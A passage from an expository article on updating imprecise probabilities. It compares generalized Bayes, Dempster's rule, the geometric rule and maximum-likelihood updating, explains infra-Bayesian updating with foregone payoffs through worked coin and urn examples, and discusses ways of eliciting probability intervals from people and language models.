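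| Coin landed tails | +0.65 | −0.80 | −0.15 |

You have paid 1.15 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays 1, so you lose 0.15 whichever one it is. The bookmaker can arrange this knowing only how you update, without any information about the coin or X.

How serious sure loss and dilation are depends on what the lower and upper probabilities mean. Gong and Meng argue that if they are prices at which you would bet, sure loss is unacceptable but dilation is fairly harmless, since a wide interval merely keeps you out of some bets. If the interval is meant to approximate an unknown true probability, as a confidence interval does, their verdict is nearly the reverse. Dilation then defeats the interval's purpose because the interval is certain to grow, while sure loss is more tolerable because two valid confidence intervals from the same data need not overlap.

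Rules between generalized Bayes and maximum likelihood can produce either dilation or sure loss. Kovach's rule keeps every member of the set whose probability for the evidence is at least some fraction of the highest. With a fraction of 0.85, the probability of heads goes from 0.6 to [0.48, 0.86], which is dilation. With 0.9, it goes to [0.62, 0.86], which is sure loss. Cheng's rule instead shrinks the whole set toward the members that best predicted the evidence, and here the change from dilation to sure loss comes exactly halfway. People may not always shrink the set by the same degree. According to Cheng, the results of a 2021 experiment by Yucheng Liang are consistent with subjects who, when the good outcome was more likely to begin with, stayed closer to generalized Bayes after good news and closer to maximum likelihood after bad news.

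### Contraction

Contraction is the opposite of dilation. Whichever cell of the partition you learn, the probability interval narrows and stays inside the old one. Gong and Meng find this no less unsettling than dilation. If every possible finding would let you exclude the same probabilities, you could apparently have excluded them just by thinking.

Under maximum-likelihood updating, the fair-coin problem produces contraction if nothing is known about how the coin and X are related. The set then contains every joint distribution that gives heads probability 1/2 and X a probability from 0.2 to 0.8. After the report "match", updating keeps only the distribution in which X always agrees with the coin, since no other gives that report probability 1. After "differ", it keeps only the distribution in which X always disagrees with the coin. X has probability 1/2 in both distributions, so its probability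 contracts from [0.2, 0.8] to 0.5, while that of heads stays at 0.5. Dempster's formula gives the same answer. Generalized Bayes drops only the distributions that gave the report probability zero, and it widens both probabilities to [0, 1]. Whether a maximum-likelihood updater dilates therefore depends on whether the coin and X are known to be independent.

Gong and Meng discuss a version by the statistician Andrew Gelman in which X is a boxer's victory over a wrestler, about which nothing is known. They suggest that each of the two answers fits a different reading of the report. A witness may have seen both events and noticed that they agreed, in which case the wide interval is reasonable. Or the witness may know that the coin determines the fight, in which case the boxer's chances are even. On the second reading, however, "match" and "differ" would each change the model, so they are no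 longer two possible findings within one model.

### The three prisoners

Three prisoners, Ana, Ben and Carl, await execution, but the authorities have picked one at random to spare. Ana asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard, who knows the outcome and does not lie, names Ben. How likely is it that Ana will live?

If Carl is the one to be spared, the guard has to name Ben. If Ana is, the guard can name either, and names Ben with some unknown probability d. The guard therefore names Ben with probability d/3 + 1/3, and

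P(Ana lives | guard names Ben) = (d/3) / (d/3 + 1/3) = d/(1 + d).

Gong and Meng match the common answers to this puzzle with assumptions about d.

| Method | Ana's chance, whoever the guard names | Assumption about a guard who is free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | [0, 1/2] | None |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | Was certain to give the name that Ana heard |
| Geometric rule | 0 | Was certain to give the other name |
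| Indifference | 1/3 | Picks either name with probability 1/2 |

Maximum likelihood also gives 1/2, because d = 1 makes the answer "Ben" as probable as it can be. If the guard names Carl, the same rule assumes d = 0. The same guard can't have both values of d, yet Ana's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever answer he gives, which is a sure loss in the same sense as before. The geometric rule makes the opposite assumptions and lowers Ana's chance to 0 on either answer. Indifference leaves her chance at 1/3 and avoids a sure loss, but nothing in the story supports it.

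Most writers on the subject accept the dilation that generalized Bayes produces, but Gong and Meng see a form of overfitting in it. The guard who produces the upper bound of 1/2 for Ana's chance after "Ben" produces the lower bound of 0 after "Carl", and vice versa, so it is a mistake to treat the two intervals as if every pair of values were possible.

A decision can be clear even when the probability interval is wide. The Monty Hall problem, which has the same structure, is an example. The host opens one of the two doors you didn't choose and reveals no prize. The probability that your door hides the prize is then somewhere in [0, 1/2], so the probability for the other closed door is at least 1/2 whatever the host's habits are, and switching is never the worse choice.

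### What the rules guarantee

Generalized Bayes cannot strictly contract an interval or cause a sure loss. Suppose that every cell of the partition raised the lower probability of A. The member of the set that gave A its old lower probability would then give A a new probability above that bound in every cell. But its old probability is an average of its new ones, so it would also have to be above the bound, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for the upper bound, and Martin (2022) gives it in a few lines in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*.

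The generalized Bayes interval always contains the one from Dempster's rule. Dempster's upper bound divides the largest probability of "A and B" by the largest probability of B. The member of the set that gives "A and B" its largest probability gives B a probability no larger than that denominator, so its conditional probability of A given B is at least as high as Dempster's upper bound. Generalized Bayes includes this member, so its upper bound is at least as high too. The same argument applied to "not A" shows that its lower bound is at least as low as Dempster's, and a similar argument shows that its interval contains the one from the geometric rule. It also contains the maximum-likelihood interval, because maximum likelihood conditions only some of the members.

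Therefore, if Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event, generalized Bayes does too. Gong and Meng prove that, for the core of a convex capacity and a two-cell partition, if either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event, the other contracts it. In their hypothetical election poll, some voters leave questions blank, so a candidate's support starts at [0.30, 0.70]. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes this to [0.17, 0.83] under generalized Bayes, [0.29, 0.71] under Dempster's rule and [0.33, 0.67] under the geometric rule. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule both dilate with the 0.6 coin, which is possible only because the theorem doesn't cover that set of probabilities.

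None of these rules has every desirable property. Generalized Bayes and the geometric rule cannot move an event's probability away from [0, 1], or total ignorance, if the evidence has a lower probability above zero. Dempster's rule can, but it is open to sure loss. Maximum likelihood can too, but it moves the probability much too far. One positive result from the 90% test takes a disease from [0, 1] to certainty. Martin suspects that generalized Bayes is too cautious, and notes that some specialists think Walley's theory already resolves nearly all of these difficulties, except possibly dilation.

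### The payoff if the evidence had been otherwise

Economists derive these rules from axioms that connect choices made after the evidence with choices made before it. Suppose that once B has happened, a maximin agent is indifferent between a bet and a sure amount x. To compare the two before the evidence, we have to specify what each pays if B does not happen. As long as both pay the same amount in that case, the amount makes no difference under a single distribution, but under maximin it can decide the comparison because it affects which member of the set is the worst case.

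*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) considers an agent who, after learning that B happened, is indifferent between a bet and a sure payoff x. The paper's condition is that, before learning this, the agent must be indifferent between x for certain and an option that pays the bet if B happens and x otherwise. If every prior in the agent's set gives B a positive probability, a maximin agent meets this condition exactly when it uses generalized Bayes.

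Gilboa and Schmeidler assign the best available prize to the case where B does not happen. The worst case is then the prior in the set that makes B most probable, which gives maximum-likelihood updating. Pires describes the resulting attitude as disappointment that B occurred. Assigning the worst prize instead leads, for convex capacities, to the geometric rule. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang 2003) summarizes the result that rules of this type must assume either the highest or the lowest payoff if the updated preferences are to stay in the same family.

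The best-prize axiom does not extend to all credal sets. Cheng takes three outcomes and the set spanned by three distributions. One is uniform, while the other two give the third outcome probability 1/2 and put the remaining half entirely on the first outcome or entirely on the second. If the third outcome is ruled out, maximum likelihood keeps only the uniform distribution, so the agent is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 on the first outcome and a sure 1/2. Now suppose the best prize is 1 and both options pay it on the third outcome. Before that outcome is ruled out, the bet has a worst expected value of 1/2, while the option that pays 1/2 on the first two outcomes has a worst expected value of 2/3. If the prize is 2 instead, both values are 1 and the agent is indifferent. Cheng therefore requires only a prize that is good enough for the bet in question, and proves that this version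 of the axiom characterizes maximum likelihood for maximin agents in general.

The choice of rule can reverse a decision. Horie considers a die for which any set of k faces has lower probability k²/36. You learn that it shows 1, 2 or 3, and you can take either 10 dollars for certain or a bet that pays 90 dollars if it shows 1. Under generalized Bayes, the lower probability of a 1 is now 1/21, so the bet is worth about 4.29 dollars and the agent refuses it. Under the geometric rule, the lower probability is 1/9, so the bet is worth exactly 10 dollars and the agent is indifferent. Under Dempster's rule, it is 7/27, so the bet is worth about 23.33 dollars and the agent accepts. Horie also proves that, for a broad class of preferences over two-outcome bets, a weak version of Bayesian updating allows only these three rules and step-by-step combinations of them. Each of these rules assumes a payoff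 for the case where the evidence had turned out differently, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule uses the payoff the agent would actually have received.

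## Infra-Bayesian updating and foregone payoffs

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose hypotheses do not include the truth about their environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020. Its agents choose by maximin, and their simplest beliefs are credal sets. They don't update by the generalized Bayes rule, because conditioning each member of the set separately can make an agent abandon the plan it originally considered best. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by carrying forward the foregone payoff, which is what the agent would have received had the evidence been different.

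### Agents that cannot list the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each some probability. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner's predictions eventually become accurate. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) begins with the problem that the truth usually can't be on the list. An agent can't hold a complete model of a world more complex than itself, and the real world contains the agent along with everything else.

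The opening part of that introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias. The coin actually lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that just repeated. The next run is twice as long and contains only the other outcome, so the error persists however much data the learner sees.

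A credal set can describe part of the truth and leave the rest open. For example, the set of all distributions in which every second toss lands heads doesn't constrain the other tosses. An agent that maximizes its lowest expected value over this set gets a guarantee that holds however the other tosses land.

The same text uses a betting game to show how a single distribution can fail. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Each answer is "yes" with probability 1/2. Bob may decline to bet, or bet on an answer, winning 1.10 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. The bet looks favorable to Bob, so he takes it. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he will get wrong. His average result is therefore 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 0.475. A maximin agent whose credal set allows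 for every way Omega might choose the question declines, because any bet could have a negative expected value.

### A plan that conditioning overturns

Suppose you hold a ticket that pays 1 if the fair coin in the coin-and-proposition problem landed heads. You know that after the informant says "match" or "differ", a dealer will offer you 0.25 for the ticket. X again has a probability q between 0.2 and 0.8. Before the informant speaks, you can compare all your possible plans.

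| Plan | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep the ticket after either report | 0.50 |
| Sell after one report, keep after the other | 0.225 |
| Sell after either report | 0.25 |

If you sell only after "match", the sale contributes half of 0.25, or 0.125. The ticket contributes the probability of heads and "differ", (1 − q)/2, which can be as low as 0.1. The minimum total is therefore 0.225, and selling only after "differ" gives the same minimum.

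Keeping the ticket is the best plan. But once the report arrives, generalized Bayes widens the probability of heads to [0.2, 0.8], so the ticket's lowest expected value falls to 0.2 and you sell it for 0.25. You do this whichever report you hear, even though you valued the ticket at 0.50 beforehand.

Like the earlier agent who paid to escape a bet it had planned to accept, you are dynamically inconsistent. But you satisfy consequentialism, which in this literature means that a choice made after the evidence depends only on what can still happen. Under a single distribution, an agent can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, because a plan's expected value is the sum of a "match" part and a "differ" part, and improving either part improves the total. Under maximin, the parts can't be evaluated separately, because both depend on the same q. The "match" part of the ticket is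 worth q/2, which is lowest at q = 0.2, and the "differ" part is worth (1 − q)/2, which is lowest at q = 0.8. Either part can be as low as 0.1, but no value of q makes both low, and together they are always worth 0.5.

The conflict goes beyond the generalized Bayes rule. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) shows this with a version of Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow. The agent's credal set gives red a probability from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, the agent bets on black or red. In one version of the game a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1.

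| Planned bet | Lowest expected value if yellow pays 0 | Lowest expected value if yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Red | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The agent plans to bet on black in the first version and on red in the second, which is Ellsberg's pattern. But after the report "not yellow", the two versions offer the same choice, so a consequentialist must choose the same color in both and abandon one of the plans. Under generalized Bayes, the lower probability is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so the agent bets on black both times.

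### The update step by step

The infra-Bayesian update does not satisfy consequentialism. Let payoffs run from 0, the worst possible, to 1, the best. Let B be the evidence, f the payoff the agent is evaluating for the case where B occurs, and g the payoff it would receive if B did not occur. The update has three steps.

1. For each member P of the credal set, keep its probabilities for the outcomes in B, but don't divide them by P(B). The result is an unnormalized measure, whose total is P(B) instead of 1.
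2. Attach a constant to this measure, equal to the payoff that P expected from outcomes outside B. This is the sum of P times g over those outcomes.
3. Subtract the smallest constant in the set from all the constants. Then divide all the measures and constants by one common number, chosen so that a certain payoff of 1 has a value of 1.

Kosoy and Appel call a measure paired with a constant an a-measure, short for affine measure. The value of f under an a-measure is the sum of f times the measure, plus the constant. The agent takes the lowest such value over the set, as in ordinary maximin.

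An a-measure needs both its unnormalized measure and its constant. Suppose the evidence had probability 0.5 under one member and 0.01 under another. Conditioning both in the usual way would erase this difference. The unnormalized measures preserve it, but without the constant, no payoff could be worth more than 0.01 under the second member. That member would then usually set the worst case because it had given the evidence so little probability. The constant corrects this by adding the member's expected payoff from outcomes that the evidence rules out.

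The whole procedure fits in one formula. Write E(f, g) for the lowest expected value, over the original credal set, of receiving f if B occurs and g otherwise. The updated value of f is

[E(f, g) − E(0, g)] / [E(1, g) − E(0, g)].

Step 3 subtracts the smallest constant, E(0, g), and divides by the common number in the denominator. Neither depends on f, so with g held fixed, the agent ranks its options after the evidence exactly as it did before. This makes the update dynamically consistent.

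If the credal set has only one member, E(f, g) is the sum of a term from f and a term from g. The term from g cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, leaving ordinary conditioning. If the set has several members, the lowest values in E(f, g), E(0, g) and E(1, g) may come from different members, and then the term from g doesn't cancel.

The formula is undefined if E(1, g) equals E(0, g), meaning that nothing the agent receives within B can change its worst case. This is the counterpart of conditioning on an event of probability zero, but whether it happens also depends on g. In the earlier ninety-ball urn, the lower probability of "blue" is 0. If the agent gets nothing when the ball isn't blue, it can't update on "blue". If it gets 1 when the ball isn't blue, E(0, g) is 1/3 and E(1, g) is 1, so the update is defined.

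In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, which handles problems with finitely many outcomes. The first two steps map straight lines to straight lines, so the program only has to store and update the corners of the set. The program evaluates the evidence and the foregone alternatives with the same payoff function.

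### The fair coin

Suppose the informant says "match", and you would have received a constant amount c after "differ", however the coin had landed. For a ticket that pays 1 on heads,

E(heads, c) = lowest value of q/2 + c/2 = 0.1 + 0.5c

E(0, c) = 0.5c

E(1, c) = 0.5 + 0.5c.

The updated value is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. It doesn't depend on c, because every member gives the report a probability of 1/2. A ticket on tails also has an updated value of 0.2, so the upper probability of heads is 0.8. The interval is [0.2, 0.8], as under generalized Bayes, and it is the same after "differ".

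Now suppose that the heads ticket would also have paid off after "differ", as it does for someone who bought it before the report and means to keep it. The foregone payoff is then 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails:

E(heads, heads) = 0.5

E(0, heads) = lowest value of (1 − q)/2 = 0.1

E(1, heads) = lowest value of 1/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.6.

A ticket on heads has an updated value of (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.8. A ticket on tails has an updated value of (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.2, so heads has the single probability 0.8 instead of a wide interval. The calculation for "differ" also gives 0.8. The same credal set and evidence therefore produce dilation with one foregone payoff and no widening with another.

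A jump from 0.5 to 0.8 after either report makes sense as a price for the ticket, though it would be absurd as an opinion about a fair coin. If you sell the ticket for x after "match" but keep it after "differ", your lowest expected value is x/2 + 0.1. This reaches 0.5, the value of keeping the ticket throughout, only when x = 0.8. If you keep the ticket after both reports, its values in the two cases offset each other, so your ignorance of X doesn't affect the total. Selling after only one report removes that protection, and the price has to make up for the loss. You therefore refuse the dealer's 0.25 and follow your original plan.

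Suppose the dealer had offered 0.60. Selling after either report would then guarantee 0.60, keeping the ticket throughout would be worth 0.50, and selling after only one report would be worth 0.40. The best plan is to sell after either report. Its foregone payoff is a constant 0.60, so the ticket is worth 0.2 after the report and you sell. But if you had planned to keep the ticket, the update would make you refuse 0.60 after either report. An agent that updates this way follows its plan, but it still has to choose a good one. Hanany and Klibanoff's definition of dynamic consistency allows for this because it requires the planned option to remain best only among options that pay the same as the plan in states the evidence rules out.

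The jump to 0.8 also resembles the behavior that allowed a sure loss under maximum-likelihood updating, but the same bets no longer produce one. Suppose the bookmaker sells you a tails ticket and then, after the report, offers you a heads ticket for 0.75. Your foregone payoff is now a tails ticket, which makes the tails ticket you hold worth 0.8 after either report. Adding the heads ticket would give you a certain 1, so you would pay at most 0.2 for it. You therefore decline the offer and avoid the loss.

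### The biased coin

With the 0.6 coin, for which "match" has probability 0.4 + 0.2q and "differ" has probability 0.6 − 0.2q, even a constant foregone payoff matters. If you hear "match" and would have received c otherwise, then

E(heads, c) = lowest value of 0.6q + c(0.6 − 0.2q) = 0.12 + 0.56c, at q = 0.2

E(0, c) = lowest value of c(0.6 − 0.2q) = 0.44c, at q = 0.8

E(1, c) = lowest value of (0.4 + 0.2q) + c(0.6 − 0.2q) = 0.44 + 0.56c, at q = 0.2.

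The updated value of the heads ticket, which serves as the lower probability of heads, is

(0.12 + 0.12c) / (0.44 + 0.12c).

The lower probability of heads rises from 0.27 at c = 0 to 0.43 at c = 1. The same calculation for a tails ticket gives 0.08/(0.44 + 0.12c), so the upper probability of heads rises from 0.82 to 0.86. The intervals are the same after "differ". They all contain 0.6, so heads dilates for every constant c, but by less as c increases.

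The two extreme intervals are those of the geometric rule and Dempster's rule. This holds for any credal set, any event A and any evidence B for which the formulas are defined. If c = 0, a ticket on A pays only when A and B both occur, so E(A, 0) is the lower probability of "A and B". E(0, 0) is 0 and E(1, 0) is the lower probability of B. The updated value is therefore

lower P(A and B) / lower P(B),

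which is the geometric rule. If c = 1, the ticket pays unless B occurs without A. Its lowest expected value is 1 − upper P(not A and B). E(0, 1) is the lower probability of "not B", or 1 − upper P(B), and E(1, 1) is 1. The updated value is

[upper P(B) − upper P(not A and B)] / upper P(B) = 1 − upper P(not A and B) / upper P(B),

which is the lower probability under Dempster's rule. Applying either argument to "not A" gives the upper probability.

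The foregone payoff also affects how an agent compares hypotheses. Infra-Bayesian agents can hold ordinary probabilities over several credal sets and use worst-case reasoning only within each set. After seeing the evidence, the agent multiplies each set's probability by E(1, g) − E(0, g), which replaces the probability of the evidence in Bayes' theorem. For the biased coin and "match", this factor is 0.44 if the foregone payoff c is 0 and 0.56 if c is 1. If the agent started with equal confidence in this credal set and in a rival hypothesis that gave "match" a probability of exactly 0.5, its confidence in the credal set falls to 0.47 when c = 0 and rises to 0.53 when c = 1.

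### What economists had already proposed

The idea of updating with a fixed foregone payoff is older than infra-Bayesianism. As Pires explains, the principle that a payoff common to two bets can't affect the choice between them comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's framework. Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped that principle in 1993 and fixed the common payoff instead.

Kosoy regards Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule as equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, and the formula shows why. After seeing the evidence, an agent prefers f to another option f′ exactly when E(f, g) is greater than E(f′, g), which is Gilboa and Schmeidler's comparison with g as the common payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler described beliefs by the choices those beliefs lead to and didn't use a-measures. Kosoy sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as combining imprecise probability with the theory of how agents learn from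 repeated interaction. Infra-Bayesianism also takes the foregone payoff from the agent's own plan instead of fixing it at the best prize.

In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, the infra-Bayesian update preserves both plans. If yellow pays nothing, then after learning that the ball is not yellow, the updated value of a bet on black is 4/7 and that of a bet on red is 3/7. If yellow pays 1, the values are 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red.

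Hanany and Klibanoff achieve the same consistency without a-measures. They condition only some members of the credal set, chosen according to the decision the agent faces. They can keep the members that give black a probability after the report from 1/2 to 4/7 if yellow pays nothing, or from 4/9 to 1/2 if yellow pays 1. A single distribution with black at 1/2 would work in both versions, unless the agent can also take a certain 19/36 when the ball isn't yellow. With that option, the original plans remain best, but to preserve them the agent must give black a probability of at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second. No credal set can satisfy both conditions, so the updated beliefs must vary with the decision.

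### Payoffs and beliefs

A natural objection to all these rules is that beliefs should not depend on payoffs. How the coin landed has nothing to do with what you would have won after a report you didn't hear. It seems even stranger for the same evidence to support a hypothesis when the foregone prize is large and count against it when the prize is small.

The usual reply appeals to dynamic consistency. Kosoy points out that one can also ask a Bayesian why today's beliefs should depend on yesterday's prior. If the answer is that later choices should be best as judged by the earlier beliefs, this leads to Bayes' rule for a single distribution and to the infra-Bayesian rule for a set. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Dynamic consistency also has practical value. A maximin agent who uses generalized Bayes may pay to avoid hearing "match"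 or "differ". A dynamically consistent agent that knows what choices it will face never needs to, because it can plan to ignore the report, and its best plan is at least as good as that one.

A committed consequentialist can ask in reply why someone who now knows that the informant said "match" should care what would have happened after "differ". *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's introduction, works through counterfactual mugging, the problem where this disagreement is sharpest. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for 100 dollars. On tails, it gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns 4,950 dollars on average and a policy of refusing earns nothing, so an infra-Bayesian agent pays. Yet once you see heads, paying only costs you money, and under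 both standard theories of choice, causal and evidential decision theory, you should refuse. The conflict arises here even with a single distribution, because the foregone payoff depends on your policy.

The reply from dynamic consistency is a good defense of using the update to guide choices, but it doesn't show that the updated numbers are beliefs about the coin. An agent could keep its original credal set, work out the best complete plan at the start, and follow it. It would make the same choices as an infra-Bayesian agent with that plan, without assigning heads a probability of 0.8. The objection is therefore right about what the numbers mean, but it gives the agent no reason to choose differently.

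Restricting the credal set can also satisfy both requirements. Hanany and Klibanoff mention a 2003 model by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider in which agents update consistently, but only on a limited collection of events. For the fair coin to be handled consistently under generalized Bayes, the set would have to combine every probability of heads from 0.2 to 0.8 after "match" with every probability in that range after "differ". The probability of heads before the report would then also range from 0.2 to 0.8. Dilation disappears only because the interval is already wide before the report, which means the agent no longer treats a fair coin as fair.

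### From the updated set back to an interval

An infra-Bayesian update can turn a credal set into something other than a credal set, as it does for the biased coin with a foregone payoff of 0.5. The table shows the two members at the ends of the set after updating on "match".

| | q = 0.2, before rescaling | q = 0.8, before rescaling | q = 0.2, rescaled | q = 0.8, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
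| Heads | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Tails | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0 |

Each constant is half the probability that its member gave to "differ". Rescaling subtracts 0.22 from both constants and then divides everything by 0.5. The weights on heads and tails then add up to 0.88 for one member and 1.12 for the other, so neither set of weights is a probability distribution. A guaranteed payment of 0.5 is then worth 0.56 under both members. It would be worth exactly 0.5 under any credal set, so no credal set can represent the updated belief.

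Gelb's introduction represents beliefs with a related kind of object that goes beyond credal sets. It measures losses instead of gains, and calls a measure whose total is at most 1 a contribution. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. One can read it as a fuzzy set of distributions, each belonging to some degree between 0 and 1. The introduction evaluates whole policies and doesn't discuss updating, but in the biased coin example the updated set is a supracontribution if the foregone payoff is the best possible, and so involves no loss. The distribution that comes from q = 0.8 belongs to it fully. The one from q = 0.2 belongs to degree 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79, which is the ratio of the probabilities of "match" under q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. Maximum-likelihood updating would have discarded the second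 distribution, and generalized Bayes would have treated it as equal to the first. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung developed a similar theory of weighted probabilities, but their agents minimize regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, whereas infra-Bayesian agents maximize the worst case.

Since the updated belief isn't a credal set, it has no lower and upper probabilities in the usual sense, and one needs a convention for reading an interval from it. The calculations above used the updated value of a ticket on heads as the lower probability, and 1 minus the updated value of a ticket on tails as the upper. Another convention uses selling prices. The lower probability is then the smallest certain payment that the agent would accept in exchange for a heads ticket, and the upper is 1 minus the corresponding price of a tails ticket. For a credal set, the two conventions always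 agree. For the biased coin after "match", they give different results:

| Foregone payoff c | Heads, from updated values | Heads, from selling prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.27, 0.82] | [0.27, 0.82] |
| 0.2 | [0.31, 0.83] | [0.27, 0.86] |
| 0.5 | [0.36, 0.84] | [0.32, 0.86] |
| 1 | [0.43, 0.86] | [0.43, 0.86] |

At c = 0.5, for instance, the heads ticket and a guaranteed payment of 0.32 both have an updated value of 0.36, so the agent would exchange the ticket for 0.32.

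At c = 0.2, the selling prices give exactly the generalized Bayes interval. This follows from Pires's condition, under which the foregone payoff equals the selling price. If both are x, the heads ticket gives x = 0.12 + 0.56x, so x = 0.12/0.44 ≈ 0.27, the lower bound for heads under generalized Bayes. The tails ticket gives x = 0.08 + 0.44x, so x ≈ 0.14 and the upper bound for heads is about 0.86. Any constant foregone payoff between 0.14 and 0.27 produces the same two prices.

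Even when the conventions agree, the interval may not determine how the agent values other bets. At c = 0, a bet that pays 0.5 on heads and 1 on tails has an updated value of 0.73. An agent whose belief was a credal set with the same interval for heads, [0.27, 0.82], would value the same bet at 0.59.

With the fair coin and a constant foregone payoff, these complications disappear. The updated belief is an ordinary credal set, both conventions give [0.2, 0.8], and an infra-Bayesian agent reports the same interval as one that uses generalized Bayes.

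## Eliciting lower and upper probabilities from people and language models

To compare the update rules with a person's actual beliefs, researchers need to find out what interval the person holds. People can state their bounds or reveal them by betting, and each method depends on some assumption about the person. For language models, most of the evidence so far comes from asking them directly.

### Statements and prices

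The simplest method is to ask for a lower and an upper probability. This works if the person understands the question as intended and answers honestly. For single probabilities, an experimenter can encourage honesty with a scoring rule, which bases payment on the report and the outcome so that only an honest report maximizes the person's expected payment. But Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no continuous rule of this kind exists for probability intervals.

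An experimenter can also ask people for the prices at which they would trade, instead of asking them to state their probabilities. In Walley's theory, your lower probability for X is the highest price you would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if X is true. Your upper probability is the lowest price at which you would issue such a ticket. With the interval [0.2, 0.8], a maximin agent buys at 0.20 or less, issues at 0.80 or more, and does neither in between. The experimenter has to ask about issuing a new ticket rather than selling one the agent already owns, because the agent would sell its own ticket for 0.20, the ticket's lowest expected value.

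This method assumes that you value money linearly and that any gap between the two prices comes only from your beliefs. People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which can create a gap even for a fair coin. *Sparks of Rationality* reports the reverse tendency in language models, which could eliminate the gap or put the "upper" price below the "lower" one.

### Why matching probabilities are not enough

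To find your matching probability for an event, an experimenter has you choose between a bet on the event and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of known contents. The experimenter varies the proportion of red balls until you are indifferent. That proportion is your matching probability, and if you hold a single distribution, it is also your probability for the event.

If you hold a set, the answer also depends on your attitude to ambiguity. A common model, which generalizes maximin, values a bet by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. The matching probability of A is then

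α × lower P(A) + (1 − α) × upper P(A),

where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity and α = 1 is maximin. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give an example in which someone has a matching probability of 0.66 for drawing a yellow chip from a bag. That could come from the interval [0.5, 0.9] with α = 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. It could equally come from [0.65, 0.75] with α = 0.9.

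Asking about the opposite event doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the same person's matching probability for "not yellow" is 0.26. All of these combinations fit both answers:

| α | Interval for yellow | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | [0.50, 0.90] | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | [0.65, 0.75] | 0.10 |
| 1 | [0.66, 0.74] | 0.08 |

The two answers determine the interval's midpoint, 0.70, but not its width. They determine only the product of the width and 2α − 1, which is 0.08. This is a problem for a test of dilation, because dilation is a change in width. In the coin-and-proposition problem, the probability of heads goes from 0.5 to [0.2, 0.8], and its matching probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8 − 0.6α. For someone with α = 0.5, the matching probability stays at 0.5, so their answers would not show the dilation.

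### Hill's partly known urns

The economist Brian Hill solved this problem by comparing the event with urns that are themselves ambiguous. Suppose you know only that every ball in an urn is red or blue, with at least a proportion r red and at least a proportion b blue. The probability of drawing red then lies in the interval [r, 1 − b]. The experimenter looks for an urn that leaves you indifferent both between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue.

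Write l and u for your lower and upper probabilities of the event. The two indifferences give

αr + (1 − α)(1 − b) = αl + (1 − α)u

αb + (1 − α)(1 − r) = α(1 − u) + (1 − α)(1 − l).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r + (1 − b) = l + u, so the two intervals have the same midpoint. Adding the equations gives (2α − 1)(1 − b − r) = (2α − 1)(u − l), so the intervals also have the same width unless α = 1/2. The urn's interval is therefore the same as yours, and finding it doesn't require knowing α. In the yellow-chip example, the person with α = 0.6 is indifferent when a 100-ball urn has at least 50 red and 10 blue balls, and the person with α = 0.9 is indifferent when it has at least 65 red and 25 blue.

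The method assumes subjects have the same attitude to ambiguity in the urn as in the event. It also takes many questions. Abdellaoui and colleagues had a computer offer up to twelve urns for each event, with two choices per urn. If an ambiguity-averse subject prefers the urn in both choices, their interval for the event must be wider than the urn's, so the next urn can be more ambiguous. Subjects then checked the resulting interval on a slider that showed which further choices it implied, and they could correct the interval. The experimenters picked one of these choices at random and paid it out.

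In one of their experiments, 101 students considered bags of green and yellow chips after seeing the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. For each bag, one group went through Hill's procedure and the other stated an interval. The median widths were:

| Earlier draws | Share of green | Width from choices | Stated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
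| 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

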